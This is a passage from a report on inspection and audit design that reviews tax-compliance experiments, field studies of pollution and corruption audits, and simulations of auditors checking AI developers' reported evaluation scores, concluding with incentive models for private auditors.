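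In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) studied a game in which standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations, and found that fines did reduce them. This result is compatible with the penalty paradox, which need not hold if the inspector collects the fines.

The same theory predicts that bonuses for compliance will encourage violations. This can happen if the inspector has to pay the bonus. Suppose the unbound auditor in the earlier game must pay 1 unit to any developer that passes an inspection. Inspecting an honest developer then costs 2 units instead of 1, and the equilibrium rate of misreporting rises from 12.5% to about 22%. A bound auditor does not have this problem, because it cannot skip the inspection to avoid paying the bonus.

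Tax experiments give mixed evidence on whether rewards increase compliance when audits are automatic. *A Survey of Experiments on Tax Compliance*, by Fonseca and Myles, lists one experiment with 63 students in which a lottery for honest taxpayers increased compliance. In another, with 86 students, rewarding people whom an audit had found to be honest had no significant effect.

### Known probabilities and automatic audits

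In a typical tax experiment, each subject receives an income, chooses how much of it to declare and pays tax on that amount. An audit reveals any undeclared income, for which the subject pays a fine. Alm, Jackson and McKee (1992) drew the audits from a bingo cage in front of the subjects, who could see that the draw was random. With a tax rate of 30% and a fine of twice the unpaid tax, subjects declared 32% of their income when the audit probability was 2%, 33% when it was 4% and 37% when it was 6%.

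Alm, McClelland and Schulze (1992) used a much heavier fine, fifteen times the unpaid tax, and doubled the tax collected before sharing it among the group. Fonseca and Myles report that subjects given neutral instructions declared 20% of their income when there were no audits, 50% when the audit probability was 2% and 68% when it was 10%. At 10%, the expected fine was 1.5 times the tax saved, so anyone who cared only about money should have declared everything. At 2%, it was only 0.3 times the tax saved, yet subjects declared half their income.

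In the model, the developer switches from always misreporting to always telling the truth as soon as the audit probability passes a threshold. The students' behaviour changed much more gradually. If developers behave like these students, an auditor that sets its probability slightly below the threshold will lose less than the model predicts, but one that sets it slightly above will still find misreports.

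An auditor committed to a mixed strategy can also inspect less often if penalties are heavier. Friedland, Maital and Rutenberg (1978) compared a fine of fifteen times the undeclared income and a 1 in 15 chance of audit with a fine of three times and a 5 in 15 chance, so the expected fine was the same. At a 25% tax rate, subjects declared 87% of their income under the rare, heavy fines and 80% under the frequent, light ones. At a 50% tax rate, they declared 66% and 57%. This agrees with Becker's case for heavy penalties, but the experiment had only 15 subjects, and Fonseca and Myles point out that it never varied the fine and the probability separately.

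Purely random selection may not be the best use of a fixed number of audits. Collins and Plumlee (1991) had 120 students earn income by decoding letters and compared three ways of auditing about a fifth of them. Students under-reported less when the auditor used a practice round to estimate their true earnings than when it chose at random. An auditor of AI developers could similarly compare a reported score with the results of related tests.

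### When people do not know the probability

Spicer and Thomas (1982) varied what 54 students in Colorado knew about the probability of an audit. This probability changed between three rounds of eight decisions. One group of 18 learned the exact figures: 1 in 20, then 5 in 20, then 3 in 20. Another group heard only that the probability was "low", "high" or "medium", and the last group heard nothing. The fine was seven times the tax evaded.

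Fonseca and Myles give the correlations between the audit probability and two measures of evasion:

| Information about audits | Correlation with the share of tax evaded | Correlation with the likelihood of evading |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | −0.25 | −0.32 |
| "Low", "medium" or "high" | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.38 |
| None | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.14 (not significant) |

The less people knew about the audit rate, the less the share of tax they evaded varied with it. A vague description of the rate still influenced whether they evaded at all, which suggests that a developer might respond to a published "high" rate of inspection without an exact figure. The correlations do not show which group was most honest overall. A group that knows nothing about the rate might show no correlation because it always evades or because it never does.

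Fonseca and Myles also conclude from the wider literature that changing the audit probability has the expected effect when experimenters announce the change, and no effect otherwise. This supports the argument that a confidential instruction to inspect more often will not deter a developer that cannot learn of it.

Two small experiments measured whether uncertainty makes people more honest on average. In one, Friedland (1982) gave 13 law students either precise or vague information about the chance of an audit. When fines were low, students declared 79% of their income with precise information and 83% with vague information. When fines were high, they declared about 86% in both cases. Thirteen people are too few to establish an effect of this size.

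In another experiment, Alm, Jackson and McKee (1992) compared a known audit probability of 4% with one that was equally likely to be 2% or 6%. Uncertainty raised the share of income declared from 26% to 48%. But when the experimenters doubled the tax revenue and shared it among the group, uncertainty lowered the share from 56% to 52%. The effects of uncertainty about the fine or the tax rate followed the same pattern.

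A developer gets little direct return from its own honest reports, so the version without the shared fund seems closer to its position. However, the gain of 22 percentage points may not be reliable. The same researchers also ran the known 4% treatment in their bingo-cage experiment, with the same tax rate and fine. Subjects in that experiment declared 33% of their income without the fund, compared with 26% in this one, and 37% with the fund, compared with 56%. The 19-point difference with the fund, between two runs of nominally the same treatment, is almost as large as the effect of uncertainty. The subjects also knew both possible probabilities and the odds of each, whereas a developer facing a secret policy knows neither.

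People who do not know the audit rate seem to rely on recent experience. Fonseca and Myles reproduce regressions from a later experiment by Alm, Jackson and McKee with 326 students. In the round after an audit, students declared about 11 percentage points more of their income if the audit probability was unannounced, but a recent audit made little difference if it was announced. A developer that doubts an auditor's published policy might likewise become more careful after an inspection and less careful after a long time without one.

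In the same regressions, compliance was about 3 percentage points lower when audit results were announced, and about 3 points higher when subjects themselves told others that they had been audited. The first result is a reason for caution about publishing completed audits, which an earlier section suggested as a way to make a commitment visible. Official results may sometimes show people that audits are rarer than they had feared. If so, publication would help only an auditor that inspects more often than developers expect.

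### An inspector that moves first but is not seen

Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied an enforcer that fixes a detection probability before the other side acts. Their 675 participants played once, online, in groups of three. One participant could take about 9 euros that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. A second, the enforcer, had already chosen the probability of detecting this, from 25% to 85%, and a higher probability cost more. The first participant knew the penalty but not the probability of detection. Either a computer, the enforcer or the third participant had set the penalty, depending on the treatment.

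The enforcer was bound in that it could not cancel detection after making its choice. When a person had set the penalty, enforcers paired heavier penalties with higher detection probabilities. Potential takers did not expect this. In each treatment, their average estimate of the probability differed by only about 3 to 5 percentage points between the lightest and the heaviest penalty. They correctly guessed which of the five possible probabilities applied in 28% to 42% of cases, depending on the treatment.

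This average combines opposing beliefs, since about a third of potential takers thought that heavier penalties meant more detection and another third thought they meant less. An AI developer that reads about a new maximum fine could draw either conclusion, so an auditor that increases inspections along with fines should announce both.

The heavier penalties still deterred people directly. The regression implies that, among potential takers who expected a low chance of detection and whose penalty was set by the third participant, about 74% took the money under the lightest penalty and 32% under the second heaviest. There was also weak evidence that people who expected a high chance of detection took the money less often.

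Friehe and colleagues did not include a treatment in which potential takers could see the probability, or one in which the enforcer could reconsider it. A direct test of commitment would keep the payoffs the same and compare three inspectors: one that chooses freely each round, one bound to a probability that the other side can see, and one bound to a hidden probability. None of the experiments above makes that comparison. The students in Huck and Müller's Berlin experiment learned to use commitment when their opponents could observe it almost perfectly, but they committed to definite actions in a game without inspections.

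The three-way test would also need inspectors who lose money when a violation succeeds, which Rauhut's inspectors did not. Theory then predicts as many violations under a hidden commitment as under no commitment, and almost none under a visible one.

### From students to a company

The effect of heavier penalties on a company depends on the auditor as well as on how carefully the company calculates. A company with lawyers and analysts should calculate more carefully than a student deciding over 50 cents, which could weaken the effect, since Rauhut and Junker attribute it to imperfect reasoning. But inspectors in the Leipzig experiment checked too rarely to make theft unprofitable under the light penalty, and more often than necessary under the heavy one. A thief who calculated perfectly would have always stolen under the light penalty and never under the heavy one. If auditors are slow to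 reduce inspections when fines rise, perhaps because their budgets are fixed for the year, heavier fines could deter a calculating developer more than they deterred the students.

The level of honesty in these experiments is harder to apply to companies. Students declared some of their income even when there were no audits, and their reasons may not have been financial. Baldry (1986) gave subjects the same choice as either a tax declaration or a gamble. Everyone given the gamble bet the maximum every time, but those given the tax declaration declared nothing in only 40 of 104 cases. Alm, McClelland and Schulze, however, found that instructions stressing audits and evasion made no difference. Fonseca and Myles doubt that students, who have little experience of paying tax, behave like ordinary taxpayers. In a company, a decision to misreport may pass through several people. Any of them might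 object, but each may also feel less responsible for the result.

Unlike the subjects in these experiments, an AI developer may also deal with the same auditor for years. Rauhut's subjects changed partners every round, and those of Friehe and colleagues played only once, so no inspector could build a reputation with a particular person or punish an earlier violation with more inspections. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe models in which a regulator inspects past violators more often, which could explain why firms often comply although the expected penalty for a single violation is low. A developer that expects a long relationship with its auditor has a reason for honesty that these subjects lacked, and more time to learn how the auditor behaves.

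## Field trials and natural experiments with real inspections

Economists have also measured how counties, village officials and factories behave under real inspections and penalties. Their behaviour when nobody is inspecting is hard to measure, because a regulator's records cover only the inspections. The most informative studies therefore use a second measurement that the inspected party did not control, such as a satellite reading or a core sample taken from a road.

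### Air pollution on a public calendar

The United States requires every county to keep the fine particles in its air below a national limit. Most measurements have required collecting filters by hand and analysing them in a laboratory. In 1993, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that a site cost about $41,000 a year with daily readings and $21,000 with a reading every sixth day. To save money, the agency lets many sites measure on only one day in six, and it publishes each year's dates at the end of the year before.

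The same arrangement did worst in the inspection game, where the auditor kept its promise but the developer knew which reports the auditor would inspect. Counties also have a strong motive to use the calendar, because if a county exceeds the limit, its factories face more inspections and larger fines, and the federal government can eventually block almost all highway grants.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to compare air pollution on the one day in six when monitors ran with the five days when they did not. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and records how much sunlight airborne particles block, in squares of ten kilometres. Near 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties, from 2001 to 2013, the air held 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The five unmonitored days did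 not differ significantly from one another. Few things other than the monitoring schedule follow a strict six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of another cause.

Two further checks support this interpretation. When 490 of the sites closed, the gap in those places went from 2.1% (standard error 0.7 points) to −0.1% (standard error 0.6 points). Zou also found no gap around more than 800 other sites that measure hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day cycle but with no legal limit to meet. Sites that take readings every day provide weaker evidence. The estimated gap there is −0.1%, but its standard error is 1.1 points, so the data could not have ruled out a gap of 1.6%.

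The limit applies to a whole county, so a county well below it gains nothing from a clean reading. This helps explain why the overall gap was only 1.6%, even though the developer in the inspection game misreports whenever it is safe. The gap was above 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been good.

The ability to respond also matters. Counties with many wood-product factories were more likely to have large gaps. These factories run at about 60% of capacity, so they can move a day's work to another day. That would be expensive for a coal-fired power station, which often runs around the clock.

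Factories do not usually see last month's readings, but local governments do, and they also decide when to warn the public about bad air. These warnings ask residents to drive less and use less energy. Zou examined 6,232 warnings and found that local governments were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day, or around 100 extra warnings. The bodies responsible for local air quality were thus helping to make the air look cleaner than it was.

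The effect on the official figures is small on average. If unmonitored days are 1.6% dirtier, readings from monitored days alone understate average pollution by about 1.3%. When the county is close to the limit, the gap is 7% and the readings understate average pollution by between 5% and 6%, an error that could decide whether the county passes.

In Zou's data, pollution rose by about 2% on formerly monitored days after a monitoring site closed, and did not change significantly on other days. The public calendar had therefore given people cleaner air one day in six without making the other days dirtier. The data do not show whether a secret calendar would have extended this benefit to every day or ended it. Local governments might have thought a one-in-six chance of monitoring too small to worry about, like the drivers in Lazear's example who speed everywhere when police are few and hidden.

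Zou considers a random schedule but sees practical problems. Staff need notice to prepare and collect the filters. Drawing the dates in secret at the start of the year would give them that notice, but local governments might pass the list on to polluters.

More frequent readings may be an alternative. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was 0.3% with a standard error of 0.3 points, which was precise enough to rule out a gap half as large as the one at six-day sites. But the EPA did not assign these schedules at random, and it tends to monitor more often where the air is worse. Zou also found signs of gaming around three-day sites far from any daily monitor, but no such signs where a daily monitor stood beside a six-day one.

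Whoever runs the monitor can also switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether more than 1,300 air quality monitors stopped recording on days when local governments had warned of bad air based on their own forecasts. They found clusters of monitors that did in 14 metropolitan areas. An auditor of AI developers that had the necessary records could similarly check whether gaps in a developer's logs fall on days when the developer's staff expected bad results.

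### Restaurants that expect a visit

Unlike the air monitors, which follow a published schedule, restaurant inspectors try to arrive unannounced, but a kitchen can sometimes tell that a visit is coming. Makofske (2019), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, found that restaurants complied better at inspections they could probably foresee than at ones they could not.

This comparison is unusually relevant because it concerns surprise rather than the number of visits. But nothing like a satellite observes the kitchens between visits, so the results show only that warning improves a kitchen on the day of the inspection, not how it looks during the rest of the year. If a health department let its visits become predictable, its scores might improve without the food becoming any safer.

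### Announced audits in Indonesia and Brazil

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied roughly 600 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. The chance of a government audit was normally about 4%. Before construction began, officials told a randomly chosen group of villages that auditors would definitely examine their projects.

To find out how much money went missing, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate what the materials, labour and transport should have cost. He then compared their estimates with the villages' accounts. The audits reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points (standard error around 4), from a little under 30% of the cost. Villages that were certain to be audited still failed to account for about a fifth of the money.

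In the inspection game, certain inspection made the developer completely honest because an inspection always revealed a misreport and a heavy penalty always followed. In Indonesia, the auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as poor bookkeeping, which are weaker grounds for punishment than proof of theft. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the paid work to relatives. They may have switched to a form of favouritism that an audit was less likely to expose, just as a developer might report a selective score instead of a false one.

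Brazil comes closer to the policy that theory recommends, with known odds and a secret outcome. From 2003, a federal agency chose municipalities for audit by public lottery. The auditors then examined how the municipality had already spent its federal money, so officials did not know the result of the draw when they made the spending decisions. (A later section discusses the lottery as a way of binding the auditor.)

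Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, tested the effect of raising the risk of an audit. The agency drew 120 municipalities and told them that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their risk for that year from about 5% to 25%. The share of procurement processes with irregularities fell by roughly 15 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig found no effect on the quality of health services or on compliance with the rules of a cash-transfer programme. The agency audited only 30 of the warned municipalities, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

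This is the best field evidence that a moderate probability of audit can deter when people know about it. Nobody at a warned municipality knew whether auditors would come, and three times out of four they did not. The result fits tax experiments, which found that changing the audit probability works when people hear about the change.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that the audit lottery had selected before with others that it was selecting for the first time. They found 8% less corruption in those audited before. An earlier audit also made later legal action against the municipality about 20% more likely.

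Both groups faced the same public lottery, so the difference probably does not come from what they knew about the odds. Avis and colleagues attribute most of it to politicians' revised beliefs about the consequences of being caught, other than losing votes. A developer might similarly know the published inspection rate and still learn from its first inspection how thorough the auditor is and what happens afterwards. The comparison cannot measure how much corruption the lottery itself prevented, because both groups were subject to it.

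### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

Unlike the auditors in the studies so far, those in the Indian state of Gujarat had a financial reason to help the plants they were checking. Since 1996, certain industrial plants there have had to send the state's pollution regulator an annual audit by a private firm, which each plant chose and paid. An auditor that reported high pollution could expect to lose the client. Audits often sold for less than it cost to take pollution readings, which suggests that many auditors never took them.

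Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to the rule in Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants in the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one for 2009 and 2010, which worked as follows:

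- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the readings.
- Independent technical staff revisited the plant after a random 20% of the auditor's visits and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

The repeat measurements, which Duflo and colleagues call backchecks, are random inspections of the auditors. An auditor taking a reading could not tell whether anyone would repeat it. The researchers also took independent readings at plants in the old system, so they could measure false reports directly in both groups, which few studies of inspection can do.

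Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported about 7% of plants over the limit, while the independent readings showed 59% over it. The journal version, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), found that the new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant.

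About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that plants in the new system emitted roughly 0.2 standard deviations less pollution than plants in the old one, which was statistically significant at the 5% level. They polluted less because the reports about them had become more accurate. The change did not involve more frequent inspections by the regulator.

The trial cannot show which part of the new system made auditors honest, because every plant in the treatment group got all of it. The inspection game suggests that the parts reinforce one another. If the developer gained 1 instead of 4 from an undetected misreport, the chance of inspection needed to keep it honest would fall from 20% to 6%. Similarly, an auditor gains little from a flattering report if the plant can neither rehire nor pay it, so occasional backchecks may be enough to keep it honest. The same 20% rate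 might have achieved much less under the old system.

Backchecks, in which someone repeats the auditor's work and compares the results, can also expose perfunctory visits, which a rule about how often to inspect cannot prevent. Backchecks are probably the most useful idea for AI from the field evidence.

Auditors assigned at random may not stay independent for long. A 2026 conference paper, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examines Chinese cities where outside firms run the air-monitoring stations. A city's characteristics did not predict which firm it got, and firms did not work in their home cities. But some cities awarded other contracts to the firm that ran their monitors, and pollution clearly fell around the time of signing. This happened where city officials were young enough for promotion, but the paper found no such effect among officials aged 58 or over. A developer could similarly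 offer consultancy work to an evaluator that a regulator had assigned to it, so it would be sensible to also ban other business between them.

### Random visits and targeted ones

A second trial in Gujarat tested whether the regulator's own inspectors could reduce pollution by visiting more often. The regulator's staff already chose which plants to inspect. For a randomly selected half of a larger sample of plants, the researchers hired engineers and scientists who had recently retired from the regulator to make extra visits. This raised the average for those plants from about two inspections a year to four.

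Duflo and colleagues reported early results in 2013. The regulator cited more violations, especially of water standards, at the plants with extra visits and threatened to close more of those plants. Their pollution was only about 0.1 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, and the difference was not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues suggested that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

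The final paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), reported that the plants with extra visits had only slightly increased their compliance, and offered poor targeting as another explanation for the weak effect. The regulator concentrated its own inspections on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest, which might receive ten a year, while half of all plants received less than one. The extra visits were not based on this knowledge and often went to plants that had little to correct.

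Duflo and colleagues then built a model of the regulator and the plants, using the experiment to estimate its main quantities. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model, because the experiment added random visits and never replaced targeted ones. The direction is still plausible, since laboratory auditors who used an estimate of true earnings also got more honest reports than those who chose people at random.

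The inspection game gives a reason. Suppose an auditor receives 100 reports and can inspect ten. Twenty come from developers that would misreport if they expected to gain from it, and the other 80 come from developers that would be honest regardless. If the auditor picks ten of the 100 at random, each report has a 10% chance of inspection, which is too low to deter misreporting, and all 20 are false. If the auditor knows which 20 come from the developers that might misreport and picks ten of those at random, each has a 50% chance of inspection, which is high enough to deter them, and all 20 are true.

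Targeting inspections can help even when the auditor's information is poor. Suppose the auditor lists 20 suspect reports and is right about only ten. Concentrating inspections on the list still deters those behind the ten from misreporting, although another ten reports, left off the list, go uninspected and are false. Duflo and colleagues found that Gujarat's regulator had poor information about pollution but still did better by using it.

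This example leaves out a drawback of targeting. A developer may learn what makes an auditor suspicious and avoid it, by reporting a score that is good but not startling. If some inspections stay random, any report might be inspected, and the auditor can also estimate how much it is missing among reports that don't look suspicious.

### More inspection or less warning

The studies measure their results in different units, so their effect sizes cannot be ranked. The table shows what each study compared and what the inspected parties knew.

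| Study | Knew the inspection rate? | Knew which cases? | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou | Yes | Yes, up to a year ahead | The same places on monitored and unmonitored days | 1.6% more pollution when unmonitored (standard error 0.4 points) |
| Makofske | Roughly | Sometimes | Visits that restaurants could and could not foresee | Better compliance at foreseeable visits |
| Olken | Yes | Yes, all of them | A certain audit and a 4% chance | Missing spending about 8 points lower (standard error about 4) |
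| Zamboni and Litschig | Yes | No | A 25% chance and a 5% chance | Irregular procurement roughly 15 points lower |
| Avis and colleagues | Yes | No | Municipalities with and without an earlier audit | 8% less corruption after an audit |
| Duflo and colleagues, audit trial | Auditors probably did | No | New assignment, pay and backchecks, and the old system | False reports about 80% less likely; pollution about 0.2 standard deviations lower |
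| Duflo and colleagues, inspection trial | Could infer it from visits | Probably not | About four visits a year and about two | A slight increase in compliance |

Only Zou and Makofske isolate the effect of advance warning. Each compares behaviour when the inspected side expects a check with behaviour when it does not, while the overall rate of inspection stays the same. Both find that people behave better when they know a check is coming. This is good evidence that a developer should not learn the inspection schedule, at least if it can adjust its behaviour quickly.

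These studies are weaker evidence that a secret schedule would make the developer honest all the time, and none of them runs the experiment needed to test that. A regulator would have to tell one group its inspection dates, keep another group's dates secret, inspect both equally often, and measure both on days without an inspection.

Olken's study, the second Gujarat trial, and Zamboni and Litschig's study all varied the amount of inspection. In Zamboni and Litschig's study, the draw stayed secret in both groups, so the result supports the claim that a higher known probability deters more, but it does not show that secrecy contributed. In the second Gujarat trial, the researchers chose plants for extra visits at random, but those visits did not necessarily surprise the plants any more than the regulator's usual ones. The disappointing result is therefore evidence against choosing where to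 inspect at random, but not against keeping the date secret.

These studies don't directly test the theory's central prediction, that an auditor bound to its policy gets more honesty from the same number of inspections than an unbound one. The EPA, the Indonesian auditors and the officials running the Brazilian lottery all announced a policy and largely followed it. No study compares them with an auditor that announced the same policy but remained free to ignore it.

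### Few developers and no satellite

A regulator of AI developers would struggle to repeat any of these trials on whole companies. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 390 companies in each group. (The Gujarat trial needed fewer plants because it took several readings at each one.) With ten developers split into two groups of five, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about two standard deviations or more, ten times as large. A regulator that introduced random inspection and saw no change in behaviour would therefore learn almost nothing about whether it works.

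Random checks are easier to apply to claims than to companies. A single report on an AI model might contain 200 checkable statements about test scores, safeguards and computing power. If ten are false and an auditor checks 40 at random, the auditor has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 20%. Checking 40 of 200 statements means checking 20% of them, the same proportion that the researchers rechecked in Gujarat, and an auditor could do this for every release without choosing between developers.

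An auditor that checks individual claims could also run a small experiment on the effect of advance warning. Before a developer writes its report, the auditor could randomly split the planned claims into two groups and, for one group only, tell the developer which claims it will check. Afterwards, an independent team would test a sample from both groups, including claims the developer had not expected anyone to check. The team would have to test about 430 claims in each group to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one, and more if errors tend to cluster by developer. Several developers could supply that many claims within a few years. They would know they were in an experiment, which might make them more careful with both groups.

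A more serious difficulty is that AI inspection has no full equivalent of the satellite data that let Zou measure pollution on unmonitored days without anyone's permission. Outsiders can freely examine a model that anyone can download, but not an unreleased one. They can also test an online service at times they choose, although the developer may be able to recognise their requests or change the model between tests.

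Backchecks carry over better to AI because they depend on access rather than remote measurement. In one respect, they suit AI better than chimneys, since a second team that reruns a test on an archived copy of a model can expect nearly the same score, provided that the developer cannot alter the archive. Smoke changes from day to day, so a backcheck on a chimney may differ from an honest earlier reading.

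How quickly a developer can respond also matters, as it did for the wood-product factories. A developer would need months to train a different model for an inspection, so it is in a similar position to the coal plant that cannot easily stop for a day. Turning on a stricter filter or giving a model more computing time during a test takes minutes. Advance notice is therefore most harmful for claims about settings that can be changed quickly. An auditor that needs a week to arrange secure access has to give such notice, much as the EPA's filters would make truly random monitoring difficult, but an auditor with standing access would not.

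An auditor of AI developers would also have less information than Gujarat's regulator for choosing whom to inspect. The regulator had inspected many of its plants before and knew which industries were dirty. An AI auditor would have only a handful of developers and little record of past misreports, so its suspicions would at first be closer to guesses. That is a reason to begin with a larger share of random inspections and reduce it as the auditor learns. Neither random nor targeted inspections will deter much if they have no consequences. In Gujarat, the additional visits led to more citations and more threats of closure, but most of the pollution continued.

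## Models and simulations of AI audits

A regulator would learn very little from a trial on ten AI developers, but a researcher can simulate any number of audits and know whether each report is true. Because the researcher has to decide how the simulated developer cheats, a simulation can show which kinds of cheating an audit would catch, but not how often real developers cheat in those ways.

### Twelve reports and four audits

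Burnat and Davidson based the timing of their benchmark on the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which very large online platforms report every six months, so twelve rounds represent six years. The reported figure could be the share of test cases that the developer's system handles correctly. The true figure starts at 0.5 and drifts slightly from round to round, and an audit always reveals it.

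In an audited round, the auditor flags the report if

|*r* − *m*| > *ε* + 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*),

where *r* is the reported figure, *m* the true one, *n* the number of cases behind the report and *ε* any extra tolerance, which is zero in the main runs. The last term is the margin for statistical noise, which an honest report exceeds about 5% of the time.

In the July 2026 version, Burnat and Davidson compare a developer that knows which four rounds the auditor will check with two that know only the number of rounds. Whenever any of the three exaggerates, it does so by 0.05.

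| Developer | Average gap in audited rounds | First flag | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the schedule and exaggerates in the other eight rounds | 0 | Never | 400 |
| Does not know it and exaggerates in every round | 0.05 | 1.3 rounds | 400 |
| Guesses four rounds, reports truthfully in those and exaggerates in the rest | 0.036 | 2.1 rounds | 257 |

Rounds are counted from zero at the first report, so 1.3 rounds is about eight months after it. Each average comes from only 30 runs. The exact long-run averages are 1.6 rounds for constant exaggeration and about 2.8 for the guesser. Keeping the draw private clearly matters, but the gap between the two uninformed developers is larger than in the simulation.

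The auditor caught both uninformed developers in every run, as one would expect when the guesser has only a 1 in 495 chance of escape. A developer that exaggerates less often has much better odds:

| Rounds exaggerated, out of twelve | Chance that the auditor checks none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

If an auditor checks a third of all reports and keeps its selection secret, a developer with one embarrassing result in six years still has a two-in-three chance of hiding it. The same arithmetic applies to proposals to sample a developer's computing workloads, which the next section describes.

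### What the exposure figure counts

Burnat and Davidson calculate exposure by multiplying the exaggeration in each unaudited round by the number of cases behind the report, then adding up the results. Eight unaudited rounds, each with an exaggeration of 0.05 and 1,000 cases, give an exposure of 400.

The guesser exaggerates in eight rounds, as often as the developer that knows the schedule. Its exposure is lower, at 257, because about a third of its exaggerations happen to fall in audited rounds, which the measure leaves out. For the same reason, the constant exaggerator has an exposure of 400, when it would have 600 if the measure included all twelve rounds. Exposure thus measures how much exaggeration goes unchecked, and a private draw can lower it without making the developer any more honest.

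The simulated developer keeps to its plan until the twelfth round, even after a flag. A real auditor would presumably demand a correction.

### Small samples and selective reports

A developer can also exploit the wider margin that the auditor allows for small samples. In another set of runs, the true figure starts at 0.30. Whenever it is below 0.40, the developer cuts its sample from 1,000 cases to 100 and adds 0.05 to the figure it reports. For a reported figure of 0.35, the margin is about 0.09, so the auditor attributes the gap to chance.

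More frequent audits don't solve this problem. Burnat and Davidson prove that under this rule, a developer with a small enough sample can exaggerate by a moderate amount in every round without being flagged, even if the auditor checks all twelve rounds. They also simulate an auditor that makes two routine checks and then audits every round once it sees a gap above 0.04. It makes eight audits, finds a gap of 0.05 each time and never flags one.

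Requiring at least 500 cases would expose this developer at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest developer whose product has few users. Another remedy would be to pool the audits. Eight audits of 100 cases give 800 cases and a margin of about 0.03, so the repeated gap of 0.05 would be too large to attribute to chance.

The benchmark also includes selective reporting. In each round, one developer makes five slightly different estimates, as a developer might by varying how it defines a metric, and reports the highest. This exaggerates the figure by about 0.045 on average, and random audits flag it after 2.3 rounds.

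Stricter auditing makes honest developers more likely to be wrongly flagged. If an honest developer's reports contain ordinary sampling error, four random audits wrongly flag at least one of them in about 20% of runs. Widening the margin to allow for the number of audits reduces this to 6.5% but delays the first flag for the selective reporter from 2.3 rounds to 2.8. An auditor that penalises flags heavily would need the wider margin, or at least a second test before any penalty.

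### From detection to deterrence

The benchmark has no payoffs, and the same detection rates can deter a developer or fail to, depending on what it gains and loses.

Suppose each exaggeration is worth 1 to the developer if the auditor does not check that round. With four secret audits in twelve rounds, a single exaggeration succeeds with probability 2/3, so a fine above 2 deters it. A developer that exaggerates in every round, even after being caught, as in the benchmark, gains 8 from the unaudited rounds. If the auditor fines it only once in total, the fine must exceed 8 to deter this.

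A fine of 4 would therefore stop the occasional exaggerator, which would probably have escaped, but not the constant one, which the auditor is certain to catch. If the first flag ended all exaggeration, the constant exaggerator would gain only 1.6 on average beforehand, and a fine of 2 would deter it. To turn the benchmark into a test of deterrence, a researcher would have to specify the fines and what happens after a flag.

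### Paying auditors for catches or for vigilance

An auditor needs its own incentive to inspect carefully. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies race to build a product and can go faster by neglecting safety. Each company must hire one of several private auditors, who are paid by the government. The model covers unsafe development rather than false reports, but the auditor's problem is similar.

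An auditor can be diligent, at an extra cost of 1, or lax. In the main example, a diligent auditor catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6 and a lax one never does. The government can pay a bounty of 1.2 for catching unsafe companies. Alternatively, it can pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back from any that let an unsafe company through, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. The auditor's payoffs are as follows:

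| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, diligent | Bounty, lax | Vigilant incentive, diligent | Vigilant incentive, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a diligent auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

(When two unsafe companies race, the auditor keeps the vigilant payment only if it catches both, with probability 0.36.)

The last row matters most because, in Bova and colleagues' model, companies see how diligent the auditor is before they decide how safe to be. A diligent auditor therefore has nobody to catch and earns no bounty, however large it is. The vigilant payment rewards the auditor for companies that behave well, and any payment above 1 covers the cost of diligence.

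In a simulation, 50 auditors and 50 companies copied their more successful peers. Bounties made almost no difference. With vigilant incentives, many but not all auditors became diligent, and companies behaved more safely when society would want them to slow down. Companies sometimes also slowed down when the risk was too low to justify it. A market of 50 companies that learn by imitation is a poor model of frontier AI, but the argument about the last row does not depend on the simulation.

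In the inspection game, where the developer cannot see whether the auditor will inspect, fining the auditor 4 for missing a misreport lowers the equilibrium rate of misreporting by as much as paying it 4 for catching one. Paying an auditor only for catches fails in Bova and colleagues' model because developers can see the auditor's effort, so the auditor earns more if it looks lax.

The vigilant payment also requires someone to discover what the auditor missed, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government would still have to monitor the industry. If the government discovers only one missed case in five, a lax auditor keeps its payment four times out of five. To make diligence worthwhile, the payment must then exceed 5 instead of 1. Backchecks like those in Gujarat are one way to find missed cases.

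### Rules that a mixture of failing models can pass

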